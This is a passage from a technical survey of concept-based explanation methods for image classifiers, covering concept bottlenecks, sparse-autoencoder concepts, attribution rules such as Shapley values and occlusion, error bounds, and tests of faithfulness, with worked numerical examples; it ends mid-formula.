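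Their argument about accuracy starts from a projection with no meaning at all. Take the two-unit layer with h = (3, 1) and output weights (2, −1), and choose two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Call their inner products with h "stripes" and "hooves". Their values are 5 and −2. Since

(2, −1) = ⅓·(1, 2) − ⁵⁄₃·(−1, 1)

a linear classifier with weights ⅓ and −⁵⁄₃ computes 5/3 + 10/3 = 5, the network's own score, and it does so for every h. The classifier has simply undone the projection.

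Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for larger layers. Suppose every latent vector lies in an m-dimensional subspace, so that h = tU, where t has m coordinates and the rows of U are perpendicular and have length 1. Let z = hR, where R contains K random directions. If K is at least m, then with probability 1

h = z(UR)⁺U

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. A linear classifier on z can therefore reproduce the original scores exactly. If the latent vectors lie on a curved surface instead, the number of random directions needed still grows in proportion to m and only with the logarithm of d, but the classifier has to be more flexible.

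They also tested random projections on real images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than the random ones.

To check the concepts themselves, the researchers used Elements, Nicolson and colleagues' synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. The frozen network had learned to identify objects in images containing several, and the new task was to classify images of a single object into 36 classes. Because the true concepts are known, the researchers could replace the trained q with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. This rule can't compensate for meaningless concepts the way a trained q can.

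| Labels used to train P | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with true concepts | Accuracy with trained q | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
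| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every model solves the task almost perfectly with a trained q, but one of them gets 4% with the correct rule, where guessing would get about 3%.

The second row shows what happens when the concept images look different from the task images. Stripes in an abstract pattern and stripes on a small square may occupy different parts of latent space, so a direction learned from one can fail on the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound on this loss:

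error on the task ≤ error on the concept dataset + ½·(divergence between the two sets of images) + (two terms that they treat as constant or negligible)

They estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their latent vectors. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of image sets, the estimates correlated with the actual errors at more than 0.9. This is probably the study's most useful result for practitioners, because the estimate requires no concept labels for the task.

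The last four rows concern wrong labels. Mistakes do little harm if they are unrelated to h, because they cancel out in training. They do harm when they are systematic, for example if the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water. P then learns to detect water. The condition for mistakes to be harmless is that, for each unit j,

E[(assigned label − true label)·h_j] = 0

The row with random noise shows how well P can survive unsystematic mistakes. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. (The activations themselves would be off by 0.25, so this P wouldn't quite satisfy the strict definition of faithfulness.)

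The study's measures don't always rank the labelling models the same way. The researchers suggest ranking the models by how strongly their mistakes correlate with the units, and on this criterion they prefer Grounding DINO, whose correlation of 0.142 is lower than CLIP's 0.152 and DINOv3's 0.155. Grounding DINO also matched the true concepts best, but its accuracy with the correct rule was by far the worst. One reason may be that each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image. Grounding DINO rarely reported anything here, and a detector like that is right about most concepts but can't identify the object.

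They also measured the cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones. It was only 0.02 for the model trained with random noise, even though that model's concepts were 98% accurate. This fits the earlier finding that accurate CAVs can point in quite different directions.

Shapes on a white background are an unusually hard test for labelling models trained on natural photographs, so the failures in the table may be worse than those in ordinary use. The argument against judging concepts by task accuracy doesn't depend on how common such failures are.

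### Concepts inside a deep network

A CBM needs a list of concepts in advance and usually places them just before the output. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a model that learns its own concepts and can have them at any layer. They took an image classifier, inserted a TopK SAE with 8,192 or 16,384 features after one of its layers, and passed only the reconstruction ĥ to the later layers. The residual can't affect the output because those layers don't receive it. This changes the classifier slightly and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

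The later layers are nonlinear, which would normally make it impossible to divide a class score exactly among the concepts. FaCT avoids this problem by using B-cos layers. Each unit in these layers multiplies its weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its input and its weights, and has no constant term. For any given input, a layer or a stack of layers therefore acts like a matrix, and the class score is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept. The layers between the pixels and the SAE have the same property, so each concept activation is also an exact sum of contributions from the pixels.

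We can't use an exact sum to predict what would happen if a concept were missing, because the matrix changes with the input. Take a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so with the cosine raised to the power 1, the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input the unit acts like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0), which assign 1.8 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. But if we remove the second coordinate, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3.

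Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts one at a time, from the largest contribution to the smallest, and recording how fast the class score and overall accuracy fell. Both fell faster than when the researchers ranked the concepts by established importance measures. At one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still outperformed the alternatives when the researchers did not delete those concepts.

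Because all classes share the same concepts, FaCT can also show what two classes have in common. In one example, the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes, which makes the mistake easier to understand than a heatmap would.

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were, on a five-point scale. The volunteers saw the ten images on which a concept was most active, with a map of the pixels that contributed to it. The sample included 200 FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 ordinary channels from the original network. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the ordinary channels in both the early and late layers.

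To test whether the pixel maps helped, the researchers also showed some groups the FaCT concepts without the maps. Ratings were about half a point higher with the maps for early layers, and 2.5 points higher for a concept that turned out to be an upward curve. But the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and we should expect a second group to rate such concepts somewhat higher with or without maps. The study also measured only whether people felt they could find a meaning, so it doesn't show that they found the right one.

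### Rebuilding labelled directions from SAE features

FaCT learns its concepts without labels, unlike a CBM. Rocchi and colleagues asked whether training with and without labels finds the same concepts. Both produce concept directions and non-negative activations, so each method can represent only weighted sums of its directions, with non-negative weights. The set of these sums is its *concept cone*. If an SAE has found the labelled concepts, its cone should contain the CBM's directions, even if it takes several SAE features to build each one.

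For each CBM direction v, the researchers looked for a sum of a few SAE directions, with non-negative weights, that was close to v. *Coverage* is the total squared length of these sums divided by the total squared length of the CBM directions. Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), so the coverage of (2, 1) is 1. The closest non-negative sum to (1, −1) is (1, 0), so the coverage of (1, −1) is 0.5.

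Coverage is a poor measure by itself. On ImageNet, a trained SAE for a ResNet-50 had a coverage of 0.17, while an untrained one with random directions had 0.87. For DINOv2, the figures were 0.01 and 0.87. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread out more, so they span a larger cone.

Another reason may be that a CBM's directions are the vectors it uses to detect concepts, while an SAE's are the vectors it adds up to reconstruct h. In the earlier example with shared noise, h is a sum of (1, 0) for the concept and (1, 1) for the noise, and the best detector is (1, −1). An SAE that recovered both parts perfectly would get a coverage of 0.5 for that detector.

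The researchers therefore also checked how well a linear regression could predict the CBM's concept activations from the SAE's. As expected, the regression explained more of the variance with the trained ResNet-50 SAE (R² = 0.71) than with the random one (R² = 0.32).

They then varied the share of features that a TopK SAE may use on each image. The results on ImageNet, for dictionaries with four times as many features as the layer has units, were:

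| Active features | ResNet-50: coverage | ResNet-50: R² | DINOv2: coverage | DINOv2: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The best compromise is therefore roughly 1–5% of features active. (Rocchi and colleagues' text gives 0.01–0.05%, but their tables show that these numbers are fractions, not percentages.) With more active features, individual SAE directions tended to resemble individual CBM directions less. For DINOv2, the average similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.07 over the range in the table.

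The best dictionary size is less clear. Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many features as units and write that coverage levels off beyond that. But in their own results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.17 at twice the number of units, 0.71 at four times and 0.94 at eight times, while R² rose from 0.71 to 0.84. Part of this rise may not be due to size itself. The share of active features stayed at 0.5%, so the largest dictionary could use about 80 features per image and the smallest, with as many features as units, only about 10. A regression also fits more easily with more inputs. On the much smaller CUB dataset, R² reached a suspicious 1.0000 with 8,192 features.

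Even when the SAE's cone contained most of the labelled directions, single features rarely corresponded to single concepts. Rocchi and colleagues paired each SAE feature with the CBM concept it correlated with most, then compared the two models' 20 most active concepts on the same image. On ImageNet, the F1 score for this overlap never exceeded about 0.17. The SAE's activations thus contain much of the information in the labelled concepts, but that information is mostly spread over several features.

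The labelled concepts are an uncertain standard. People labelled the bird attributes, but the 3,545 ImageNet concepts came from the automatic labelling used for VLG-CBM, whose concepts failed almost completely under the correct rule on Elements. A mismatch on ImageNet may therefore come from the labels rather than the SAE.

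## Attributing an output to concepts and to units

In a concept bottleneck with a linear last step, each concept contributes its weight times its activation to the output. An ordinary network has no such weights, because it computes its output from h, not z. To learn how much each concept matters, we first have to connect the concept activations to the output.

### Putting the reconstruction into the network

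The usual way is to replace h with its reconstruction ĥ = zD and run the rest of the network on that. The output becomes ŷ = f(zD), which is a function of the concept activations, so we can differentiate it. By the chain rule,

∂ŷ/∂z_k = ∇f(ĥ)·d_k

A concept's derivative is therefore a sum of the units' derivatives, weighted by the entries of the concept's direction. In the two-unit example, where the output weights are (2, −1), the derivative is 2 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2.

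When ĥ = h, this is the same sensitivity that the TCAV score uses, as Fel and colleagues point out in their 2023 comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF. When the reconstruction is inexact, the gradient is taken at a different point in latent space, so the two sensitivities can differ if f is nonlinear. For example, if the output is h₁h₂, its gradient is (h₂, h₁), and the sensitivity along d₁ at h = (3, 1) is 1. If the dictionary contains only d₁, the reconstruction is (3, 0), where the sensitivity along d₁ is 0.

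### Dividing a score among concepts

A derivative depends on how much of the concept is present only through the point where we compute it. To get a contribution, we need a rule that also uses the activation. We list five common rules below, all of which treat an activation of 0 as the absence of the concept.

- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies z_k by ∂ŷ/∂z_k.
- **Occlusion** sets z_k to 0 and records how far ŷ falls.
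- **Insertion** starts with every activation at 0, restores only z_k and records how far ŷ rises.
- **Integrated Gradients** multiplies z_k by the average of ∂ŷ/∂z_k along the straight line from 0 to z.
- **The Shapley value** is the average rise in ŷ when concept k is added, over all the orders in which we could add the concepts one by one.

If S is a set of other concepts and ŷ(S) is the output when only the concepts in S are active, the Shapley value is

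φ_k = Σ_S [|S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!]·[ŷ(S ∪ {k}) − ŷ(S)]

With 25 concepts, an exact calculation needs about 33 million outputs, so analysts usually estimate it from a sample.

If f is linear, all five rules give z_k(w·d_k), which is 4 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2 in the running example. If f is nonlinear, the rules can disagree completely. Suppose two concepts each have an activation of 1, and two networks both give a score of 10. In the first network, the score is 10·z₁z₂, so both concepts must be active. In the second, it is 10·(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂), so either concept alone is enough to produce the score of 10.

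| Rule | Contributions if both are needed | Contributions if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Insertion | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Shapley value | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Attributions from Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value add up to the score in both networks, but they don't distinguish the networks. Occlusion and insertion distinguish them, but their attributions add up to 0 or 20.

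Attribution to units has this problem too, since the same rules apply to h. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two methods of scoring the attention heads and MLP blocks of five language models. Both methods approximate the effect of replacing a component's activations with those from a slightly altered prompt. One multiplies the difference in activations by an average gradient, and the other replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back from the output. Their scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the sets of components the two methods selected overlapped by 23% (components in both sets as a share of those in either). The first method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method mattered more than the task.

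The Shapley formula can also divide quantities other than the output for one input. Yeh and colleagues describe ConceptSHAP, which replaces ŷ(S) with a measure of how accurately the best possible classifier could predict the labels from the concepts in S, so each concept gets one importance score for the whole model. Suppose the label says whether an odd number of m concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. A classifier that knows all m concepts is always right, but one that lacks even a single concept can only guess. ConceptSHAP gives each concept 1/m of the credit, while occlusion would give every concept all of it.

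All of these rules attribute the output to directions, so they give misleading results when directions are entangled, as TCAV does. For example, if 90% of the cats in a dataset are white and 90% of the dogs are black, "cat" may look important even if the model relies only on colour. Yeh and colleagues describe the causal concept effect, a measure that avoids this problem by changing the concept in the input and comparing the outputs. But this requires pictures in which the animal changes and its colour doesn't, which usually have to come from a controlled dataset or a generative model.

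### The best ranking when the rest of the network is linear

Fel and colleagues used three tests to compare rules for ranking concepts by importance. The deletion test sets concepts to 0 one at a time, starting with the most important, and a better ranking makes the output fall faster. The insertion test adds concepts back, and a better ranking makes the output rise faster. The third test removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in output with the total importance of the concepts removed.

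They proved that gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a masking method called RISE all get the best possible result on all three tests if h comes from the layer just before a linear output. Here the output from the reconstruction is

ŷ = b + Σ_k z_k(w·d_k)

where b is a constant. Removing concept k lowers ŷ by z_k(w·d_k), no matter which other concepts are already gone. The quickest way to lower the output is therefore to remove the concepts in order of this quantity. Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are equal to it. (The paper's appendix gives half this value for Integrated Gradients, apparently by a slip that leaves the ranking unchanged.) RISE averages the output over random masks that leave concept k intact, which adds a constant and halves the differences between concepts but keeps their order.

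The result doesn't apply to the gradient alone or to the Sobol index, the measure that CRAFT uses. If concept A has a derivative of 2 and an activation of 0.1, and concept B has a derivative of 1 and an activation of 5, the gradient ranks A first, although A contributes 0.2 and B contributes 5. The Sobol index multiplies the activations by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the output's variance is due to each concept. In the linear case, it equals the square of the concept's contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions of all concepts. A concept that lowers the score by 6 therefore ranks as high as one that raises it by 6.

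The proof makes no assumption about the dictionary, so the four rules would also be optimal for a dictionary of random directions. It concerns the order of the concepts in ŷ and does not show that ŷ is close to y or that the concepts are meaningful.

When f is nonlinear, the effect of removing a concept depends on what has already been removed, and the proof no longer holds. Suppose a zebra score is 10 if the photograph shows stripes or a mane, plus 4 if it shows grass, and this photograph shows all three. Occlusion assigns 0 to stripes, 0 to the mane and 4 to grass, so the deletion test removes grass first. The score falls from 14 to 10, stays at 10 when either stripes or the mane is removed, and drops to 0 when both are gone. Removing stripes and the mane first would give scores of 14, 14, 4 and 0, which are lower on average. The Shapley values are 5 for stripes, 5 for the mane and 4 for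 grass, so they give this better order.

In experiments with eight importance measures on a ResNet-50, average results on all three tests improved towards the end of the network. Fel and colleagues recommend the last layer because of these results and because it also scored better on their measures of concept extraction. But an explanation at the last layer leaves out the earlier computation. It might show that "stripes" added 4 points without showing how the network detected them.

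Because these importances are calculated for each image, Fel and colleagues also grouped the images of a class by their most important concept. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of lemon images. The network was less reliable when the most important concept was one they describe as a pile of round, yellow objects, and it classified only 40% of those images correctly. The same analysis suggested that the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

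### When the two accounts are equivalent

An explanation through concepts and an explanation through units can describe exactly the same output. Suppose D is an invertible square matrix, so that z = hD⁻¹ and ĥ = h. Gradient-times-input then gives the same total in both spaces, even if f is nonlinear:

Σ_k z_k(∇f·d_k) = ∇f·(Σ_k z_k d_k) = ∇f·h = Σ_i h_i ∂f/∂h_i

Only the division of the total changes. Concept k supplies z_k d_ki of the activation of unit i, where d_ki is the ith entry of d_k. We can multiply each of these pieces by the derivative for its unit and arrange the results in a table. For h = (3, 1) and z = (2, 1), we get:

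| | Through unit 1 | Through unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Concept 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The row totals show how much each concept contributes to the score, and the column totals show the same for each unit. Concept 2 raises the score by 1 because it adds 2 through unit 1 and subtracts 1 through unit 2. The two explanations are consistent, but we can't work out one from the other without the individual entries.

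Some attribution rules produce contributions that don't add up to f(h) − f(0). For the output h₁h₂ = 3, this difference is 3, but occluding either unit lowers the output by 3, so the units' contributions add up to 6. Removing concept 1 changes h to (1, 1) and lowers the output by 2, while removing concept 2 changes h to (2, 0) and lowers it by 3, so the concepts' contributions add up to 5. With Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the contributions always add up to f(h) − f(0), whether they are assigned to units or to concepts.

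The total for gradient-times-input also stays the same if a dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, provided that the dictionary reconstructs h exactly. Such a dictionary can still divide the score of 5 in more than one way, as in the earlier example with three concepts.

### What happens to the residual

If the dictionary contains only d₁, the best reconstruction of h = (3, 1) is 3·d₁, so ĥ = (3, 0) and the predicted score is 6. The residual is (0, 1), which contributes −1 and brings the score back to 5.

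In the opening section, hiding concept 2 left a gap of +1 because we computed the concept activations with a dictionary that still contained d₂. If we recompute them without d₂, the activation of concept 1 rises from 2 to 3 and the gap becomes −1. The missing part can therefore appear to help or hurt the score, depending on how we compute the remaining activations.

When f is linear, we can limit the error without knowing which concepts are missing:

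|y − ŷ| = |w·(h − ĥ)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖h − ĥ‖

Here the limit is √5 × 1 ≈ 2.24, and the actual error is 1. The error reaches the limit only if the residual is parallel to w. A residual of (1, 2) is longer but would cause no error, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0.

One way to treat the residual is to list it beside the concepts as an extra contribution. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) explains that Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which represents each concept by a subspace instead of a single direction, does this. If f is linear, the contributions of the concepts and the residual add up exactly to y. But this would be true for any concepts, even a single random direction, because the residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave out.

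Reporting the residual's contribution as a single number can also hide large contributions that cancel. A contribution of −1 could come from one missing concept that lowers the score by 1, or from two that contribute 20 and −21. The residual may even contain part of a listed concept, if the dictionary's direction for that concept is slightly wrong. Setting the concept to zero then removes only some of its effect.

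The other treatment discards the residual, as ICE does. Its contributions and the output layer's constant add up to ŷ, so the explanation describes the score that the reconstruction would get. In our example, a reader sees a contribution of 6 and no sign that the network's score was 5. If a rival class scores 5.5 with or without the reconstruction, the network predicts the rival, but it would predict the class we are explaining if it used the reconstruction. Showing y beside ŷ would reveal the gap of −1 but not its cause.

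### Guarantees, and how tight they are

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 turns these relations into general bounds. It treats any method that computes z from h and reconstructs ĥ from z as an autoencoder, regardless of how the method learned its concepts. It then defines four errors, each a root mean square over a distribution of inputs:

- the *reconstruction error*, between h and ĥ
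- the *fidelity error*, between y and ŷ
- the *additivity error*, between ŷ and the sum of the contributions plus a baseline, which is the value of ŷ when all concepts are 0
- the *attribution error*, between y and that same sum

The first bound assumes that f is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant L such that moving h by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. It follows that

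fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

For a single linear score, L = ‖w‖, which gives the limit of 2.24 in our example. For several layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but it may be far too large.

The second bound follows from the triangle inequality:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The additivity error is zero if the output is an affine function of z (a weighted sum plus a constant), as it is when f and the decoder are both affine. The output from the reconstruction is then the baseline plus the contributions z_k(w·d_k), so the attribution error equals the fidelity error. With d₁ alone, both errors are 1. The encoder can be nonlinear, because the contributions are computed from z. K-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs all have affine decoders, so the two errors are equal when these methods explain a class score at the last layer. The errors generally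 differ for probabilities, because the step that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear.

For a curved function of z, Kůr and colleagues prove a weaker bound for gradient-times-input, occlusion and insertion:

additivity error ≤ M·√(average of ‖z‖⁴)

Here M limits how fast the gradient of ŷ can change as z changes.

They checked the bounds on a ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet images for each of three random seeds, fitting the concepts on half of the images and measuring the errors on the other half. They used PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts.

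Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25–27% of its bound. Slightly earlier, after the last block but before the network averages the vectors from all grid positions, it was 9–11%. The choice of method and the number of concepts made little difference. The bound allows for a residual that lies entirely in the direction to which the output is most sensitive, but the real residuals were spread over many directions. At the earlier point, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over the grid.

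A bound that is four to ten times too large can't show that an explanation is accurate unless the reconstruction is already very good, which it wasn't in this experiment. With the affine decoders, the score of the predicted class was off by about 6 points, and all of this error carried over to the contributions. If a rival class's score stayed the same, an error of 6 points would change the odds between the two classes by a factor of about 400. An error this large is perhaps unsurprising, since at most 50 concepts had to serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

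Kůr and colleagues also trained new predictors on the concept activations to test whether the decoder was causing the fidelity error. The best of these reduced the error by only about 9%, which suggests that the concept activations lacked most of the information needed to eliminate it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a better predictor might exist.

The bound for curved functions was much looser. With the nonlinear decoder, it exceeded the actual attribution error by two to three orders of magnitude, and it was only an estimate because the researchers had to calculate M from samples. Gradient-times-input attributions summed to nearly ŷ, with an additivity error of at most 0.25. With 50 concepts, the additivity error reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion.

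Occlusion's attribution error was still smaller than the fidelity error, because the difference between the sum of its contributions and ŷ partly cancelled the difference between ŷ and y. A sum close to the network's score is therefore weak evidence that the individual contributions are right. As Kůr and colleagues say, the guarantees don't cover what the concepts mean either. Enough random directions would reconstruct h perfectly, and if f is linear, every error would then be zero.

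### Choosing concepts by their relevance

Most of the methods so far first find concepts that describe h and then determine which ones affect the output. A concept such as grass may help reconstruct the latent activations for photographs of St Bernards without affecting the score for that class. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the output to choose the directions.

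They start with an attribution to units and write it as h_i c_i, where c_i measures how the output responds to unit i. For gradient-times-input, c is the gradient. They then insert an orthogonal matrix U and its inverse into the network, which leaves the output unchanged. Each block of columns U_k defines a subspace, whose relevance is

R_k = (U_kᵀh)·(U_kᵀc)

Because U is orthogonal, these relevances add up to h·c, the same total as the units' relevances.

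The first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of hcᵀ + chᵀ. Ordinary PCA without subtracting the mean is the special case c = h, which does not use the output.

For our single input, with h = (3, 1) and c = (2, −1), the matrix has rows (12, −1) and (−1, −2). Its first eigenvector is close to (1, −0.07), and the relevance of that direction is about 6.04, which is more than the whole score of 5. The remaining direction has a relevance of −1.04 and contains the evidence against the class. A reader who sees only the first PRCA component misses that evidence.

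To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues kept only one direction of the latent activations and traced its relevance back to the pixels. They computed the relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. They then removed patches of the image, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers in the table mean a faster fall.

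| What remains of the latent activations | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| The most relevant unit | 7.67 | 4.55 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 |

On VGG16, an older image classifier, a single PRCA direction did better than the full latent vector. Chormai and colleagues think this is because the full vector contains negative evidence that hides mildly relevant parts of the image. The two-unit calculation shows how PRCA removes such evidence. An explanation scores well on the test by finding pixels that support the class, so leaving out evidence against the class doesn't lower its score.

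Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides latent space into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images, and it discourages solutions in which one subspace takes most of the relevance. With four subspaces on VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81 on a version of the patch test, compared with 3.20 when the researchers replaced c with h. On the newer network NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96, so information about the output didn't always help. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because this version removes patches for all four subspaces at once.)

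DRSA also helped correct a known fault in VGG16, which uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence that a picture shows a carton. One of the four subspaces for "carton" responded strongly to these watermarks. To test the correction, the researchers took images of cartons and of four similar classes, and added watermarks to a quarter of the images without cartons. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but that requires making those images first.

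The researchers subtracted only the relevance above the subspace's average for cartons, because the subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark, especially negative ones. Each subspace had a quarter of the layer's dimensions, so it could easily contain such a mixture. A subspace selected for its relevance is likely to matter to the output, but it can still combine several concepts.

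## Measuring whether a concept explanation is faithful

A list of concept contributions can look convincing even if it is wrong, so it needs to be checked against the network. A deletion test removes the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. A surrogate test computes an output from the explanation and compares it with the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja found that every method they reviewed came with a different test, so the published results cannot be compared.

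### Deleting concepts

The existing deletion tests remove concepts in different places:

- **In the pixels.** ACE paints a concept's image segments grey and measures how often the network still gets the class right. MCD fills the area with an invented background instead, and its successor HU-MCD masks the area in a way that simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped image.
- **In the weights.** CDISCO, which finds concept directions by a method closely related to PCA, sets the network parameters associated with a concept to zero.
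- **In concept space.** CRAFT sets z_k to 0, reconstructs h from the remaining concepts and measures the fall in the class score.

Only CRAFT's test computes the output from the concept activations. The other tests run the original network with altered pixels or weights. They can show that an image region matters, but not that the activations describe h accurately.

Kumar and Ahuja consider all these tests unreliable, for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. In the two-unit example, h = (3, 1), the concept activations are (2, 1) and the score is 5. We could delete concept 1 in at least three ways:

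- Setting its activation to 0 leaves h = (1, 1) and a score of 1, a fall of 4.
- Setting it to its average over the dataset, say 1.5, leaves h = (2.5, 1) and a score of 4, a fall of 1.
- Subtracting everything in h that lies along d₁ leaves h = (0, 1) and a score of −1, a fall of 6. This also removes part of concept 2, because the two directions overlap.

A more accurate method would average the output over the values the deleted concept might have taken, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

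The second reason is that deletion can produce activations unlike any that a real input produces, and training puts little constraint on what a nonlinear network does with them. Suppose concept 1 is "wheel" and concept 2 is "car body", and wheels are always at least as active as car bodies. Let the score be

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 10·max(0, 2h₂ − h₁)

The last term equals 10·max(0, z₂ − z₁), so it is zero for every real photograph. But deleting the wheels from h = (3, 1) gives (1, 1) and raises the score from 5 to 11, so wheels would appear to count against the class. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack that exploited this weakness by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This hid the model's dependence on an undesirable feature from methods that use such inputs.

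This second objection is weak against CRAFT's test just before a linear output, because a linear function applies the same weights to realistic and unrealistic activations. It is stronger against tests that change pixels, because those changes pass through many nonlinear layers. The first objection applies wherever the change is made.

### Completeness and reconstruction

A surrogate test leaves the input and the network alone. The *completeness score* that ConceptSHAP distributes among concepts comes from such a test. Yeh and colleagues define it as

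η = (a_z − a_r) / (a_h − a_r)

Here a_h is the network's accuracy, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and a_z is the highest accuracy the network's remaining layers can reach when a mapping converts the concept activations back to latent space. If the network is 90% accurate, the best mapping reaches 72% and guessing gets 10%, then η = (0.72 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.78. An analyst can tell from a low η that it's worth looking for more concepts, but can't tell this from a TCAV score. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced ConceptSHAP, also defines a per-class version of η that uses only inputs from that class.

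The score compares predictions with the true labels, not with the network's predictions, so a network and a surrogate that are both 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of inputs if their mistakes fall on different inputs. The score can also exceed 1 when the mapping corrects some of the network's errors.

The mapping can also hide the direction of a concept's influence. For a single yes-or-no concept c and a network with outputs +1 and −1, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the main term of the score is

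½ + ½·Σ_c Pr(c)·|E[output | c]|

Suppose half of all photographs show stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 80% of these and 10% of the rest. If "zebra" counts as 1 and any other answer as −1, the average outputs are 0.6 and −0.8, so the term is 0.85. The term would also be 0.85 if the network answered "zebra" for 20% of the striped photographs and 90% of the rest, although stripes would then make the answer "zebra" less likely. The same paper notes that learning the mapping can take a long time.

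In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) measure faithfulness without learning a mapping. They reconstruct the latent activations as ĥ = zD and run the network's remaining layers on the result. They report how often the predicted class stays the same and the relative error in the score, Σ|y − ŷ| / Σ|y|. They fitted a separate dictionary of 5 to 50 concepts to each class of ImageNet and of a bird dataset. PCA was the most faithful and k-means the least. NMF came close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew.

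With 30 or more concepts, classifying images from the PCA or NMF reconstructions reduced accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where exact explanations are important, people could discard the network's last layers and use the approximate model instead. The explanation would then match the model in use perfectly, but that model would differ from the original, as with a post-hoc concept bottleneck. Their measurements were lenient, because they computed the score error only for the correct class and considered only five candidate classes when comparing predictions.

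### A sum the reader can do

In both tests, a function that the reader never sees turns the concept activations into an output. To reproduce that output, someone who reads "stripes: 2, mane: 1" would have to rebuild about two thousand unit activations and then apply the output layer to them. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should reflect the mental computation we expect of the reader, so it should be as simple as possible. They also want it to use everything in the explanation, including the importances, and the comparison to cover all classes.

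Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each activation by its importance and adds up the results. For class i,

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik·z_ik

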